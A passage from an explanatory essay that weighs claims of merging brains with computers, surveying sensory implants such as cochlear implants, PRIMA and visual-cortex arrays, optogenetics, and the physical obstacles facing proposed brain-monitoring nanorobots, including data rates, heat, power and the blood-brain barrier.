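But a sample of neurons reveals only what its own region does. The four arrays in Card's study cover about 40 square millimeters, or 0.02 percent of the surface of the cortex. They can't detect what a person sees or remembers unless it also affects the neurons there. Fine detail, such as a particular memory, may also depend on a few neurons that a sample would miss. Experiments in which an animal repeats one simple task can't show whether it does, because the task may make the neurons vary together.

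Training would be a problem even with enough electrodes. The decoders for speech and movement learned from examples in which researchers knew what the person was trying to do, because a screen displayed the sentence or target or because the person confirmed that the decoded sentence was right. Neuralink's model can learn general features of the signals from unlabeled recordings, but someone still has to establish what those features mean. That is easy for the word "water" and much harder for a vague sense that an argument is wrong, which the person may not be able to put into words.

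## Could signals written into the brain replace the senses?

A merger would need a link that can write signals into the brain as well as read signals from it. Kurzweil's most ambitious use for such a link is full-immersion virtual reality, in which a simulated world replaces everything a person sees, hears and feels. Implants can already restore enough hearing for conversation and enough sight to read large letters, but they all deliver far less than a healthy sense organ, and none can shut out the real world.

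Kurzweil described the idea in a 2002 lecture, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Nanotech-based visualization*. Billions of tiny robots would sit beside every nerve fiber coming from the senses. They would do nothing while the person wanted to stay in the real world. When the person wanted to enter a virtual one, the robots would suppress the real signals and supply the ones the person would receive if the virtual world were real. In the interview *Ray Kurzweil*, from Press and Appearances, he said he expected shared environments of this kind by 2030.

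### What full immersion requires

Robert Freitas, who wrote *Nanomedicine*, considered the plan feasible. In The Kurzweil Library's *Interview with Robert Freitas (Part 2)* (2005), he said the robots would have to tap the optic and auditory nerves, suppress or replace their signals, and insert new ones. This takes fewer connections than Kurzweil's "billions" suggests. Each optic nerve has about a million fibers and each auditory nerve about 30,000. Even with the nerves for touch, the total is a few million, compared with 86 billion neurons in the brain.

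| Sense | What the device must supply | How to block the real signals | Closest existing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | An image for each eye that shifts as the eyes move | Cover the eyes | Retinal and visual-cortex implants |
| Hearing | Sound, including the differences between the ears that reveal direction | Ear protection, which blocks most of it | Cochlear implant |
| Balance | Rotation, tilt and acceleration | No simple way | Experimental inner-ear implants |
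| Touch, temperature and pain | Sensations anywhere on the skin | Block the nerves or spinal cord | Electrodes in the cortex |
| Body sense | The position of every joint and the effort of every muscle | Block the nerves or spinal cord | Electrodes in the cortex, in early experiments |
| Smell and taste | Combined responses of hundreds of types of receptor | Control the air and the mouth | Early experiments only |

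Current implants mostly don't have to suppress real sensations, because their users have already lost the sense being replaced. A healthy person could close their eyes and wear earplugs, but would still feel the chair and the pull of gravity. High-frequency current can stop a whole nerve from conducting. The device would then have to insert artificial signals on the brain's side of the block, and the user would need some other warning of a real injury.

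Movement needs similar treatment. In remarks printed in *Information Technology Symposium*, Kurzweil imagined users walking and moving their arms in the virtual world. The system would have to detect each command, pass it to the simulation and keep the real limb still. The brainstem does something similar during dreaming sleep, when it keeps most muscles slack but spares breathing. Implants in the motor cortex can already detect some intended movements, but the people using them are paralyzed, so the implants don't have to keep the limb still.

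### Why electrical stimulation is crude

A pulse of current changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby neurons and makes some of them spike. How many spike depends on where the electrode is. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain in *Shape perception via a high-channel-count neuroprosthesis in monkey visual cortex* that electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex need currents of around a milliampere and activate several millimeters of tissue. Electrodes inside the cortex need about a hundredth as much current and activate cells within a few hundred micrometers.

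That is still a lot of cells. The human brain sample that researchers mapped after epilepsy surgery has about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimeter. At that density, a sphere extending 0.2 millimeters from the electrode's tip contains

4/3 × π × 0.2³ × 16,000 ≈ 540 neurons

The visual cortex has even more, because its neurons are closer together. Not all of them will fire, but the current can also trigger axons that pass by on their way elsewhere.

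Natural signals depend on which cells fire and when. In the retina, some ganglion cells respond when a spot gets brighter, and adjacent ones respond when it gets darker. A pulse that makes both kinds fire together produces a pattern that no real image would. Each pulse also tends to make the affected cells fire at the same time, whereas natural spikes are spread out.

### What cochlear implants prove

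The cochlear implant is the most successful device for writing signals into the nervous system. A microphone picks up sound, and a processor splits it into frequency bands. Each band controls an electrode in the cochlea, the spiral tube of the inner ear, where nerve fibers lie in order of pitch. Engineers can therefore predict roughly what pitch each electrode will produce.

A cochlear implant has only 12 to 22 electrodes, or at best about one for every 1,400 fibers of the auditory nerve. Yet many users can follow speech in a quiet room, and some can use a telephone. The sound is often strange at first and becomes easier to understand over months of practice. This is good evidence for Kurzweil's side, since it shows the brain can learn to use a signal much poorer than the natural one.

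But speech is unusually easy to understand from a poor signal. In 1995 Robert Shannon and colleagues reduced recordings to as few as three bands of noise, and people with normal hearing could still recognize most of the words in simple sentences. Recognizing melodies and following conversations in a noisy restaurant require much finer detail, and implant users have trouble with both. Adding electrodes helps only up to a point, because current spreads through the fluid in the cochlea and neighboring electrodes stimulate many of the same fibers.

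Adaptation also depends on a person's history. Adults who were born deaf and receive an implant late in life usually understand much less speech than people who once could hear or deaf children who receive one early. Even a very good result for a deaf person would be a severe loss for someone with normal hearing, who would give up most music to enter the virtual world.

### Reading with 378 pixels

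The best results for sight come from PRIMA, an implant from the American company Science Corporation. It treats geographic atrophy, a late stage of macular degeneration that kills the light-sensitive cells in the center of the retina. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 38 people with an average age of 79.

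Surgeons slide a chip two millimeters wide under the dead patch of retina. Glasses with a camera project the scene onto the chip in near-infrared light, and each of its 378 pixels converts that light into current. The current stimulates bipolar cells, which normally receive signals from the light-sensitive cells and pass them to the ganglion cells, so the retina can still do some of its usual processing. Argus II, an older implant, stimulated the ganglion cells directly and also triggered axons from distant ones, which distorted the image.

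Of the 32 people who took the one-year test, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before surgery. The average gain was 25.5 letters, about twice what magnifying aids usually achieve, and the largest was 59. Much of the improvement came from the glasses' zoom, which enlarges the image up to 12 times. Without the zoom, users' vision averaged 20/417, meaning they had to stand 20 feet from something a person with normal sight could make out from 417 feet. That is almost exactly the sharpest vision possible with pixels a tenth of a millimeter wide, so the brain seems to have used all the detail the chip could provide.

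After a year, 27 of the 32 reported using the device at home to read letters, numbers or words. But their answers to a questionnaire about how poor vision affected their lives showed no change, though Holz and colleagues note that the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough for people who see so little. The trial had no control group, and the manufacturer analyzed the data. Nineteen participants had a total of 26 serious complications, most of which occurred soon after surgery and resolved quickly.

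PRIMA received European approval in July 2026, and Science Corporation is seeking American approval through a route for devices that treat small groups of patients (Stan, 2026, *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*). The company has also developed pixels 22 micrometers wide, which should improve acuity to about 20/80, according to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A chip the size of PRIMA's could hold about 7,800 of these pixels, less than 1 percent of the number of fibers in the optic nerve.

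Even a much sharper PRIMA would not provide immersion, because it only fills a gap in the center of vision with a black-and-white image, and users still see the real world around it. Users also depend on the manufacturer for support. About 400 people received Argus II before its manufacturer discontinued it in 2019 because of financial problems. In one long-term study, all ten participants had stopped using it, mainly because it performed poorly and took a lot of mental effort.

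### Spots of light in the visual cortex

Retinal implants can't help people whose optic nerves no longer work. Another option is to stimulate the primary visual cortex, which contains a map of the visual field. Applying electric current to one point on this map makes a person see a spot of light, called a phosphene, at the matching place in front of them. Surgeons have produced phosphenes this way in people who had been blind for decades.

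*Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a 57-year-old woman, blind for 16 years, who had an array in her visual cortex for six months. Of the 96 electrodes, 88 produced phosphenes, or perceived spots of light, and she could distinguish between spots produced by electrodes only 0.4 millimeters apart. When the researchers stimulated several electrodes at once, she could identify some letters and the boundaries of objects.

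Orion, an implant with 60 electrodes on the brain's surface, needed a different method. When researchers stimulated several electrodes together, two participants saw no coherent shape. The participants could identify seven letter shapes when the researchers stimulated electrodes in sequence, much as one might trace a letter on someone's palm. But tracing would be a slow way to show a changing scene.

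Chen and colleagues tested a much larger implant in two sighted monkeys. It had 1,024 electrodes, 896 of them in the primary visual cortex. The monkeys had learned to identify letters on a screen by looking at a matching target. The researchers then stimulated 8 to 15 electrodes at once, in the shape of one of two letters. One monkey chose correctly 81 percent of the time and the other 71 percent, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

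Both monkeys did better than chance within the first few trials with a new set of electrodes. When the pattern didn't resemble a letter, they were still guessing after 100 trials. This is strong evidence that they saw something like the letters and hadn't just learned which target to choose. But they only had to choose between two letters, which is much easier than reading a page.

The implant did not last. In *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that the share of tested electrodes producing phosphenes fell from 98 to 24 percent over 20 months in one monkey, and from 93 to 5 percent in about three months in the other. They tested different sets of electrodes early and late, so these figures don't track individual ones, but the signals the implant recorded also got worse. Scar tissue had pushed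 the cortex down by up to five millimeters.

The monkeys' natural sight also suffered. In the part of the visual field that the implant covered, they detected a small dot about 65 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent elsewhere. Such a loss would matter more to a healthy user of virtual reality than to a blind person, who may have little sight to lose. Packing 16 stiff arrays close together may have caused the damage, since after 19 months the four arrays in Card's participant still recorded spikes well. Full immersion would need far more electrodes than either implant had.

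Stimulation can also cause seizures. Researchers interviewed the families of 12 people with visual-cortex implants and learned that three of the recipients had had generalized seizures, which the researchers attributed to the stimulation.

| Implant | Location | Electrodes or pixels | What users could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | Inner ear | 12 to 22 | Follow speech in quiet |
| Argus II | Retina | 60 | Locate objects and get around more easily |
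| PRIMA | Retina | 378 | Read words with magnification |
| Orion | Surface of visual cortex | 60 | Identify seven letter shapes |
| Fernández and colleagues | Inside visual cortex | 96 | Identify some letters |
| Chen and colleagues, monkeys | Inside visual cortex | 1,024 | Tell two letters apart |

The number of electrodes is a poor guide to how useful an implant is. The retinal implant PRIMA has about one pixel for every 2,600 fibers in the optic nerve. The ratio for a cochlear implant is similar, but sight requires much more detail than understanding speech does. Writing signals into the visual cortex is also harder than writing them into the retina, because neurons in the cortex have already begun to analyze the image.

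### More electrodes do not guarantee sharper sight

Ione Fine and Geoffrey Boynton built a computer model of the visual cortex that predicts what people see when researchers stimulate it. They used the model to simulate an implant with 45,000 electrodes that each activate just one neuron, far more precise than any existing device. In Discover Magazine's *Brain Implants Like Neuralink's Blindsight Help Restore Sight, But Face Pixel Problems*, they compare a movie of a cat in 45,000 ordinary pixels with the same movie through the simulated implant. The ordinary movie is sharp, but the implant version loses most of the detail, though the cat is still recognizable.

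Each neuron in the visual cortex responds to a pattern of light and dark over a small area, and these areas overlap, so the neurons don't act as pixels. An implant could do better if it took into account the pattern each neuron responds to, but someone would have to measure those patterns first. This is very hard in a blind person, who can't look at test images. A sighted user could, so calibration might be easier for virtual reality than for medicine.

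Neuralink is developing an implant of this kind, called Blindsight. In 2025 one of its engineers reported that stimulation made a monkey look toward a virtual target in more than two-thirds of trials. The company had promised a first human implant by the end of that year, but no patient has received one, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026) reports that Musk said again on December 3, 2026, that the first was coming soon. The FDA has given Blindsight a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but doesn't mean that the device works.

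Musk expects signals written into the brain to provide low-resolution sight at first and eventually better-than-normal sight, even for people who have never seen. Fine and Boynton's simulation gives reason to doubt that the resolution would become that high. The experience of adults born deaf also suggests that a brain that has never had sight might not learn to use the signals well.

### Touch and the position of the body

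Electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch can produce sensations that seem to come from a person's own hand, but making these sensations feel natural is harder. *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* describes tests with three people who had spinal cord injuries in the neck but could still feel part of a hand. The researchers pressed on that part, then asked which of two kinds of stimulation felt more like the touch. A simple pattern that varied the strength of the current to imitate natural nerve activity felt closer on 32 percent of the electrodes, but not on the rest.

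Armenta Salas, Bashford and colleagues (2018), in *Proprioceptive and cutaneous sensations in humans elicited by intracortical microstimulation*, also used stimulation to produce sensations of body position, as well as sensations on the skin. This is only a first step toward controlling such sensations. To make someone feel that they were climbing a ladder, a device would have to supply matching signals for the fingers, arms, legs and back many times a second, and suppress the feeling of lying still.

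Signals for balance would have to match those for the other senses. Surgeons have given small groups of patients experimental implants that stimulate the nerves from the inner ear's semicircular canals, which detect rotation. Other organs in the inner ear detect gravity and straight-line motion. Their nerve fibers are harder to stimulate separately because neighboring fibers respond to different directions.

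### Controlling chosen cells with light

Optogenetics could be less crude than electrical stimulation. Certain algae make proteins that let ions through a membrane when light hits them. Researchers put the gene for such a protein into a harmless virus, along with a stretch of DNA that switches the gene on only in certain types of cell. They inject the virus, and the cells that make the protein then fire in response to light. Other proteins let light silence a cell, and full immersion needs this to suppress real signals.

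In 2021, José-Alain Sahel and colleagues described a blind man who had received a gene of this kind in one eye. Wearing goggles that converted the scene into bright amber light, he could locate and touch objects on a table. Zhou and colleagues still describe optogenetics for blindness as a treatment in early trials, with unproven benefits.

The brain is harder to target than the retina, which light reaches naturally. Deep areas would need light sources inside them, and these give off heat. The virus also has to reach every cell the device is meant to control, and doctors can't easily remove the gene afterward. That risk may be acceptable for treating blindness, but it is harder to justify for better virtual reality.

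The DNA switch can select a type of cell but not an individual one. To control single neurons, researchers have to aim the light at them. In mice, they have used holograms to activate small groups of chosen neurons in the visual cortex, and the animals responded as if they had seen the corresponding pattern. These experiments require a large microscope and a window in the skull. Science Corporation is trying another approach, an interface that uses lab-grown neurons to connect electronics to the brain.

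### What a headset can do without surgery

Kurzweil expected glasses to come before nanorobots. In an undated interview with Big Think, he predicted that glasses would make virtual reality about as realistic as the real world within ten years, and that devices inside the body would take 20 to 25 years.

For sight and hearing, a headset has a large advantage because it sends signals through healthy eyes and ears. The retina converts the image into the right spikes in all million fibers of each optic nerve, so engineers don't need to know the neural code. Apple's Vision Pro, which went on sale in 2024, has about 23 million pixels across its two displays, which is about 30,000 times as many per eye as PRIMA. It also blocks the real view by covering the eyes.

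Headsets do much less for the other senses. Many people feel sick when the image moves but their inner ear detects no motion. Gloves can vibrate or resist the fingers, moving platforms can tilt the user, and a weak current through the skin behind the ears can create a feeling of swaying. None of these can convincingly reproduce an embrace or a long fall.

The case for putting devices in a healthy person's nervous system therefore rests mainly on touch, balance and body sense. Implants are also least advanced for these senses, whose real signals are the hardest to block.

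## Could very small devices reach every neuron?

Wired electrodes could reach every neuron only by destroying much of the brain, so Kurzweil expects nanorobots traveling in the blood to make the connection. No known law of physics rules out such nanorobots, but nobody has built one. The most detailed plan depends on a kind of manufacturing that doesn't exist, and the devices researchers have tested in animals either are much bigger than a cell or can do only a small part of the job.

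### From molecular machines to a brain/cloud interface

The idea goes back to Eric Drexler, an American engineer. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described assemblers, machines that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond. Assemblers could make almost anything with atomic precision, including more assemblers. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes one possible part, a robot arm 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter) long, made of a few million atoms and with roughly 100 moving parts.

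In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999), Robert Freitas proposed stationing nanorobots beside the neurons that carry signals from the senses, where they could monitor anything a patient consciously perceives. He wants to build them from diamond-like materials for strength. Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle lead the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aims to create a factory that could mass-produce the nanorobots.

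Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019), in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, extended the idea to the whole brain. Freitas is one of the authors, and another, Amara Angelica, works for Kurzweil's company. Their plan has four main kinds of robot:

| Robot | Number | Volume of each (cubic micrometers) | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoneurobot | 86 billion | 10 | Sits inside a neuron where the axon begins and records its spikes |
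| Gliabot | 85 billion | 10 | Sits inside a glial cell and helps pass data along |
| Synaptobot | 24 to 242 trillion | 0.5 | Records the spikes that reach a synapse and changes in the synapse's structure |
| Transport robot | 1 trillion | 20 | Carries 24 synaptobots at a time from the blood into a neuron |

The robots would send their data through a network of optical fibers that other robots would have installed in the brain. The fibers would take up 30 cubic centimeters and connect to transmitters that send the data to a supercomputer. Martins and colleagues thought all this conceivable within 20 to 30 years, or between 2039 and 2049. Kurzweil expects it in the 2030s.

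### Can anyone build such machines?

A factory would have to finish about 7.7 million synaptobots every second to make 242 trillion for one person in a year. Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, disagreed about whether such manufacturing is possible. Their letters appear in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

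Smalley had raised two objections in 2001. He argued that to control a reaction, an assembler would need fingers to hold all the atoms involved. But fingers are also made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms would bond to them and could not be released. Drexler replied that no assembler he had proposed used such fingers. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to their neighbors, so a machine only has to bring the molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do in cells.

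Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. Known enzymes work in water and can't make steel or a silicon crystal, so a machine that relied on them could build little beyond the materials of living things. Smalley wanted to know whether Drexler had a chemistry that was as selective as an enzyme but needed no water.

Drexler answered that a nanofactory would use no enzymes or liquid. Conveyors would carry molecules to tiny positioning devices, which would press them together. In a solution, molecules collide at random and often react in ways the chemist doesn't want. A machine could keep the wrong molecules apart and repeatedly bring the right ones together at the best angle. By his calculations, it could perform about a million such steps a second as reliably as a digital circuit.

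Smalley was unconvinced. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He had seen no convincing argument that a machine could control more than a very short list of reactions this way.

Drexler was right that the fingers were irrelevant, and Smalley in effect accepted this when he moved on to enzymes. His question about the list of reactions was a better objection, and calculations alone can't answer it. Experimenters have moved single atoms on surfaces since 1990, which shows that some mechanical control is possible. But building a robot with a computer, sensors and a motor would take a long sequence of different reactions, and nearly all of them would have to happen without a mistake.

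### Warm, wet and sticky

Even if a factory could build the robots, they might not work inside the body. The Kurzweil Library's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) lists three reasons for doubt from the physicist Richard Jones. For something as small as a nanorobot, water is so thick that the machine would stop almost as soon as it stopped pushing. Water molecules would constantly jostle its parts (Brownian motion). Surfaces also attract each other strongly at this scale, so parts tend to stick together.

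Drexler's designs deal with the jostling by making the parts very stiff. Physics gives a simple formula for how far heat typically moves a springy part from its resting position:

distance = √(kT ÷ stiffness)

At body temperature, kT (Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, as in Landauer's formula) is 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter, the formula gives

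√(4.3 × 10⁻²¹ ÷ 10) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹ meters

This is about a seventh of the distance between neighboring atoms in diamond, so heat alone wouldn't stop a stiff enough arm from placing a molecule accurately. Jones accepts that a solid block of diamond is very stiff, but he expects machines only nanometers across to be rather floppy. The floppier they are, the more energy could leak from their working motion into heat.

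Freitas and Merkle replied to Jones that these were research problems that did not rule the machines out. They said engineers could coat the robots to keep proteins from sticking to them and protect the gears in sealed housings. Their book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the sticking problem back to 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman suggested running tiny bearings dry, and cites Drexler's detailed analysis of it in 1987.

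Jones replied on his blog, Soft Machines, in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*. Coatings that repel proteins work well in the laboratory, he wrote, but the body still clears coated particles from the blood fairly quickly, and nobody fully understands why. A sealed housing can protect a computer chip because only electrical signals have to pass in and out, but a nanorobot also has to exchange molecules with its surroundings. Jones had seen no convincing design for an opening that admits only the right molecules. This objection is weaker for a robot that only measures voltage, since it might need to take in little except fuel.

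Drexler's supporters can point out that molecular machines already exist. Ribosomes in every cell assemble proteins from instructions, and motor proteins haul cargo inside axons. Jones agrees that cells prove advanced nanotechnology possible. But as he explained in the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, cells' machines are soft and flexible and depend on Brownian motion, unlike scaled-down versions of ordinary machinery.

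Drexler objected that evolution had no chance to produce machines that work without water, so their absence from living things doesn't show that they are inferior. In a reply on Soft Machines, Jones said he wouldn't rule out Drexler's machines working in a near-perfect vacuum at 3 degrees above absolute zero. This concession does little to support the case for robots in the brain, which would have to work in warm salt water.

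Progress since then has been slow. Jones told an interviewer that design software had brought some progress on three of the problems he set out for Drexler's supporters in 2005, but that the work seemed to have stopped around 2008. Freitas and Merkle blamed a lack of money and said there had been "zero years" of intense research on diamond-like machines. Jones disputed this but acknowledged that none of his objections proves the machines impossible. *Nanotechnology* (1995), an online notebook by an admirer of Drexler, noted in a July 2026 update that even people Drexler inspired had ended up working on technology that was "more wet, stochastic and dirty" than rigid machines.

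### From the blood into the neuron

If the robots existed, the first stage of their journey would be fairly easy. A transport robot would measure about 3.2 by 2.5 by 2.5 micrometers, small enough to fit through brain capillaries, which are about 5 to 8 micrometers wide. The capillaries are about 40 micrometers apart, so no neuron is more than two or three cells away from one.

Leaving the capillary is much harder. The cells that line the brain's blood vessels fit together so tightly that they keep about 98 percent of small molecules out of the brain. Researchers have found gaps of about half a micrometer in this blood-brain barrier, but a transport robot is five times as wide as these gaps. Martins and colleagues suggest that robots could imitate white blood cells, which get through even though they are 7 to 10 micrometers wide. The lining cells move apart to let a white blood cell pass and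 keep a seal around it to prevent leaks. Doctors can also open the barrier temporarily with ultrasound or a drug called mannitol.

The number of crossings may be a bigger problem than the method. To deliver 242 trillion synaptobots in loads of 24, the transport robots would have to cross the barrier about 10 trillion times. The brain's capillaries have a total surface of about 20 square meters, so there would be one crossing for every two square micrometers of wall. Since each robot covers about six square micrometers, an average of three robots would have to pass through every spot on the wall, and then pass back out to fetch the next load.

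Once inside a neuron, a synaptobot would travel at up to one micrometer a second, about as fast as the cell moves its own mitochondria. At that speed, traveling ten centimeters along an axon would take 28 hours, which is slow but acceptable for a permanent installation. Width is more of a problem, because a cube-shaped synaptobot with a volume of 0.5 cubic micrometers would be 0.79 micrometers wide, while the axons in one large bundle of human nerve fibers average only 0.73. Martins and colleagues expect only a small percentage of synaptobots to have trouble getting through, which seems optimistic unless the robots are long and thin.

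At one per synapse, synaptobots would also take up about 120 cubic centimeters, or 9 percent of the brain. Martins and colleagues consider this just within Freitas's proposed safe limit of 1 to 10 percent. But in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) assumed that a recording device should displace no more than 1 percent. They called this a first guess, since the animal experiments they cited had displaced less than 0.1 percent.

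An average for the whole brain is also misleading, because some regions have far more synapses than others. According to the 2019 plan, the neocortex has 164 trillion synapses in 590 cubic centimeters. One robot per synapse would fill 14 percent of that volume, which is above even Freitas's limit. The plan allows one robot to monitor up to ten synapses, which could reduce the share filled to 1.4 percent and cut the number of deliveries to a tenth.

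### How much data the robots would send

The 2019 plan takes its data rate from *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots* (2012), in which Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas divided the brain into regions and neurons into three types with different firing rates. For each region, they multiplied the average firing rate by the number of synapses. This gave 4.31 × 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second.

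They then estimated that each spike carries 6 to 24 bits of information, depending on how often the neuron fires. Part of this is in the timing of the spikes. The rest is in their exact shape, which one study suggested carries about three times as much information as the timing. Their total, which averages 12.8 bits per spike, is

4.31 × 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 12.8 bits ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second

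The energy needed to send this depends on the energy per bit. At one picojoule, a trillionth of a joule, it comes to

5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second × 10⁻¹² joules = 55,000 watts

That is more than 2,700 times the brain's own 20 watts, and nearly all of it would end up as heat. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that a mouse brain could get rid of about 40 milliwatts of extra heat through its blood without warming by more than two degrees Celsius. Scaled up by weight, that gives a limit of roughly 100 watts for a human brain. The limit is only approximate, but 55,000 watts is about 500 times higher.

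However, the data rate is almost certainly far too high. It implies that the average synapse receives about 18 spikes a second, more than 100 times Lennie's estimate for the cortex.

The figure also counts each spike thousands of times, because the robot at every synapse the spike reaches would report it separately. Martins and colleagues acknowledged this and called their number an upper limit. They still wanted to record every synapse, because a synapse changes the signal that passes through it. But a computer that stored the strength of each synapse could calculate much of this effect from the neuron's spikes alone, and the robots could send updates when the strength changed.

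Reporting once per neuron saves an enormous amount of data. If a robot sends a 1 for each millisecond in which its neuron fires and a 0 for each millisecond in which it doesn't, 86 billion neurons produce 8.6 × 10¹³ bits a second. Most of these bits are zeros, so the robots can compress them. Marblestone and colleagues give a formula for the minimum number of bits per second:

H = 1,000 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

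where p is the chance that the neuron fires in a given millisecond. A neuron that fires five times a second has a p of 0.005 and needs 45 bits a second. One that fires once a second needs about 11.

The energy per bit matters just as much. In 2013, the chips in contactless cards and tags used about 78 picojoules to process and send a bit. A switching operation inside an ordinary computer chip used about a thousandth of a picojoule. The table shows the power needed at both values and at one picojoule.

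| What the robots send | Bits per second | At 78 picojoules per bit | At 1 picojoule | At 0.001 picojoules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every spike at every synapse (2012 estimate) | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | 4.3 megawatts | 55 kilowatts | 55 watts |
| One bit per neuron per millisecond | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 6.7 kilowatts | 86 watts | 0.09 watts |
| The same, compressed, at 5 spikes per second | 3.9 × 10¹² | 300 watts | 3.9 watts | 0.004 watts |
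| The same, compressed, at 1 spike per second | 9.8 × 10¹¹ | 77 watts | 1 watt | 0.001 watts |

The data link might be feasible, because sending each neuron's spikes once, in compressed form, could cut the power from 55 kilowatts to about one watt without reducing the energy needed per bit. These figures exclude the power needed to compress the data and to send signals back into the brain.

The connection from the head to the cloud benefits in the same way. Martins and colleagues mention an undersea cable that can carry 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits a second across the Atlantic. One person would need about 345 such cables at the 2012 rate, but about 160 people could share one at the lowest rate in the table.

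### Power and heat inside the brain

Synaptobots would give off heat when they compute as well as when they send data. Martins and colleagues give each one a computer that can do about 100 million operations a second. If all 242 trillion ran at full speed, they would do 2.4 × 10²² operations a second, more than the data center Colossus 2 can do. Even if each operation erased just one bit, they would produce at least 72 watts of heat under Landauer's limit. Real chips use several hundred thousand times that minimum energy. Most of these computers would therefore have to be idle nearly all the time, or use reversible computing.

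The robots must also detect the spikes. Outside a neuron, a spike changes the voltage by only 10 to 100 millionths of a volt, and Marblestone and colleagues calculated that amplifying this signal takes at least 60 billionths of a watt. With one amplifier for every ten neurons, the amplifiers for a whole human brain would need more than 500 watts.

Recording from inside the cell would take far less power. A spike changes the voltage across the membrane by about a tenth of a volt, at least a thousand times the signal outside the cell, so the amplifier can tolerate more noise. The power an amplifier needs falls with the square of the noise it can tolerate, so one that tolerates a hundred times as much noise needs a ten-thousandth of the power. By this reasoning, amplifiers for all 86 billion neurons would need only about half a watt in total. This is one of the best arguments for using nanorobots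 rather than electrodes outside the cells.

Getting power to the robots is another problem. Marblestone and colleagues considered a chip ten micrometers wide that, like the chips in contactless tags, runs on ten millionths of a watt. Powering it with light would take about 300 kilowatts per square meter, some 300 times the intensity of full sunlight. A magnetic field would work even less well, because a coil that small would pick up only about 15 quadrillionths of a watt.

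A robot could also burn glucose from the blood, as cells do. An ideal fuel cell 25 micrometers wide could produce about 11 millionths of a watt, just enough for the same chip. But fuel cells in 2013 delivered only about a millionth of the steady power for their size that this would require. Synaptobots are far smaller, and if 242 trillion of them shared 100 watts, each could use only 0.4 trillionths of a watt.

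Radio is a poor way to get the data out. Antennas have to be about a wavelength apart to send separate signals. At 10 gigahertz the wavelength is three centimeters, so only a few dozen transmitters would fit in a human brain. Lower frequencies have longer wavelengths, and higher ones lose more power in the tissue.

Ultrasound is more promising because sound travels much more slowly than light. At 10 megahertz its wavelength is 0.15 millimeters, which leaves room for hundreds of millions of separate transmitters. Brain tissue weakens the signal, but about a thousandth of the power would still arrive from a depth of six centimeters. Bone weakens it far more, so the receiver would have to be under the skull. Marblestone and colleagues also considered infrared light a good candidate, at least for a mouse.

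### Staying in the brain and getting out

The immune system is good at removing small foreign objects from the blood. At least 90 percent of injected nanoparticles end up in other organs instead of the brain. Proteins soon stick to the surface of a foreign particle, even one made of diamond, which is chemically inert and doesn't poison cells. White blood cells called macrophages can swallow objects 20 micrometers across, much larger than any of the proposed robots. Martins and colleagues don't expect well-designed robots to provoke the brain's immune cells, but nobody can test this until such a robot exists.

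They also describe the procedure as fully reversible. A working robot might be able to leave the way it came, but a broken one couldn't. If 1 percent of 242 trillion synaptobots failed each year, about 2.4 trillion more broken robots would accumulate inside the neurons every year. Transport robots could bring replacements, and perhaps remove the broken ones if they could find them. But the body replaces very few of its neurons, so any damage to them would probably be permanent.

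### What researchers have tested

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that electronics could already communicate with neurons in both directions without touching them. Jones looked up the two studies Kurzweil cited and reported on Soft Machines that the first showed two-way communication, but only with neurons grown directly on a transistor. The second described a way to attach tiny semiconductor crystals to neurons, and only suggested that future devices might use them to control a cell.

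Since then, several groups have tested small wireless or injectable devices in animals:

| Device | Size | Where tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural dust | 3 millimeters long | A nerve and a muscle in rats | Reported electrical activity by ultrasound |
| Neurograins | About 0.25 millimeters wide | The surface of a rat's cortex | Sent recordings by radio |
| Injectable mesh | Centimeters long, but fits through a 0.1-millimeter needle | Inside the brains of mice | Recorded single neurons for at least eight months |
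| Magnetoelectric particles | About 30 nanometers | Deep in the brains of mice | Changed the brain's electrical activity |
| Electronics carried by immune cells | Smaller than a cell | An inflamed area deep in the brains of mice | Stimulated nearby neurons |

Neural dust transmits information by reflecting ultrasound. Govil explains in *Nanoparticle BCIs* that ultrasound makes a crystal in the device vibrate, and the voltage from a nearby nerve slightly changes the vibration. A receiver can detect the change in the returning sound, so the device needs no transmitter. The inventors of neural dust proposed scattering thousands of specks 10 to 100 micrometers wide through the cortex. But the version that Dongjin Seo and colleagues tested in rats in 2016 was about 2.4 cubic millimeters, 240 million times the volume of an endoneurobot, and it was outside the brain.

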